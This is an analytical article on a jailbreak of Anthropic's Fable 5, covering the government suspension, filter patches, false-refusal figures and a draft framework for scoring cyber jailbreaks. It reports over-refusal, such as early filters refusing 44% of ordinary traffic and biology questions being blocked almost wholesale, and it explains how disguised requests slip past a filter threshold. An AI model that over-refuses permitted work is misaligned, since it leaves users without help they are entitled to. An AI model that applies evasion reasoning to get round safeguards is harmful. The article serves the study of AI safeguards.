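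Anthropic later provided fairly strong evidence about how dangerous this jailbreak was. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. Anthropic also acknowledged that Fable 5 had written code to exploit one flaw, a fact missing from its first statement, but even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though it also reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. There was no agreed way to judge the jailbreak's severity on the Friday of the directive, and CNAS described it as still contested two weeks later.

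The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed both were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure is for the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gave no figure for variants. Peng and colleagues' retrained filters did less well against variants. Fable 5 returned 19 days after the directive, though some of that time presumably went on negotiation and government testing. If a developer took 19 days to patch each serious jailbreak, kept its model online meanwhile, and faced two new ones a month, an average of about 1.3 would work at any time.

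### Do false refusals accumulate?

Patching could also fail by making the model gradually less useful. Suppose each patch wrongly blocks another 0.05% of harmless requests. After a year of two patches a month, the system would refuse about 1.2% of harmless requests (1 − 0.9995²⁴). If each patch blocked another 0.5%, it would refuse about 11%.

The errors don't have to add up like this, because a developer can retrain one filter on all the attacks and complaints so far, which may correct old mistakes while covering new attacks. Anthropic's general-purpose filters refused 44% of ordinary traffic in the first prototype and 0.05% in the 2026 design.

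The record for Fable 5 is less complete:

| Date in 2026 | Change | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | New cyber filter | More harmless coding requests flagged, no figure |
| 7 August | New biology filter | About 85% fewer biology requests diverted |
| September | Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false refusals in cybersecurity |

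The missing figure for July matters most because the July change was the patch. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about the restrictions at launch. If the September reduction is measured from the July level, 40% of July's false refusals remain, and cybersecurity users would be better off than at launch only if the July patch had multiplied false refusals by less than 2.5.

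Part of the September improvement also came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 help people find software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, so within three months Anthropic was allowing much of the behaviour that had led to the suspension. Attackers and defenders can now both get this help without a jailbreak.

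The biology change was larger but is weaker evidence about patching, because the filter had been strict since launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company initially blocked almost all biology questions because building a more precise filter would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained it. Users can now get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. The system still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their work without some form of vetted access.

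Relaxing a filter may reduce its margin. In the earlier example, if the blocking threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.6, a disguise would have to lower a dangerous request's score by just over 0.2, instead of 0.5, to get it through. A more accurate filter can avoid this by giving harmless requests lower scores, and Anthropic says the new biology filter is better at telling benign from dual-use requests. Anthropic also says it checked that the filter still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no measure of how well the filter resists jailbreaks.

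Anthropic also tried safeguards that it could release more quickly. When Fable 5 launched, some restrictions on using it to develop advanced language models were invisible to users. In a message quoted by Willison, the company explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because attackers can probe them, whereas it could release invisible ones quickly with very few false refusals. It nonetheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and made the restrictions visible. While they were invisible, honest users could not tell when a safeguard had affected their results.

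### Deciding what to fix first

A developer that receives many jailbreak reports has to decide which are urgent. Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a similar framework for cyber jailbreaks. It is a draft, open for comments until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet.

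The framework has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each scale:

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
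| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how far the others can move it. A zero means that ordinary policies and security practices should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless.

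Take an invented jailbreak that lets a model both discover vulnerabilities and write malware as well as it could without safeguards. Paid testers find it using special access, and it needs an expert to steer every step. Its scores then change as follows:

| Situation | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the testers know it | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone posts it online | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
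| Someone builds it into a program for novices | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Freely available models can do the same | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The sum doubles from 6 to 12 over the first three rows, although the jailbreak hasn't changed. In the last row, the jailbreak offers attackers nothing new, so the zero for capability gain overrides the other scores. The best time to patch this jailbreak is at the stage shown in the first row, while its likelihood scores are still zero.

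An earlier draft by Anthropic used the same moving baseline and illustrated it with Log4Shell, a real software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would also score zero for capability gain.

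Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's draft, objects that jailbreak severity scores leave out where the model is running and what it can access there. CVSS base scores have a similar weakness, since they don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The article cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than picking them at random.

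The article also argues that people will doubt a framework run by the companies whose models it rates. Its writer helped found a rival scoring project, but the objection is reasonable. The Frontier Model Forum's six member firms include Amazon and Anthropic, which were on opposite sides of the Fable 5 dispute, so both have a say in the scale. CNAS would instead have US government agencies assess each jailbreak by reproducing it, trying variants and testing it on other companies' models. Its proposed scale also measures whether a jailbreak keeps working past one exchange in long agentic tasks, which the Forum doesn't score separately.

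Patches are also hard to prioritize because a jailbreak's severity can change. The Forum compares a jailbreak with what attackers can already get elsewhere, including from models with weaker safeguards. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that provided only what people could already get from Grok 4.5 would therefore score zero for capability gain, and Anthropic might reasonably postpone fixing it. If xAI then fixed Grok, the unpatched Fable 5 jailbreak could suddenly become serious.
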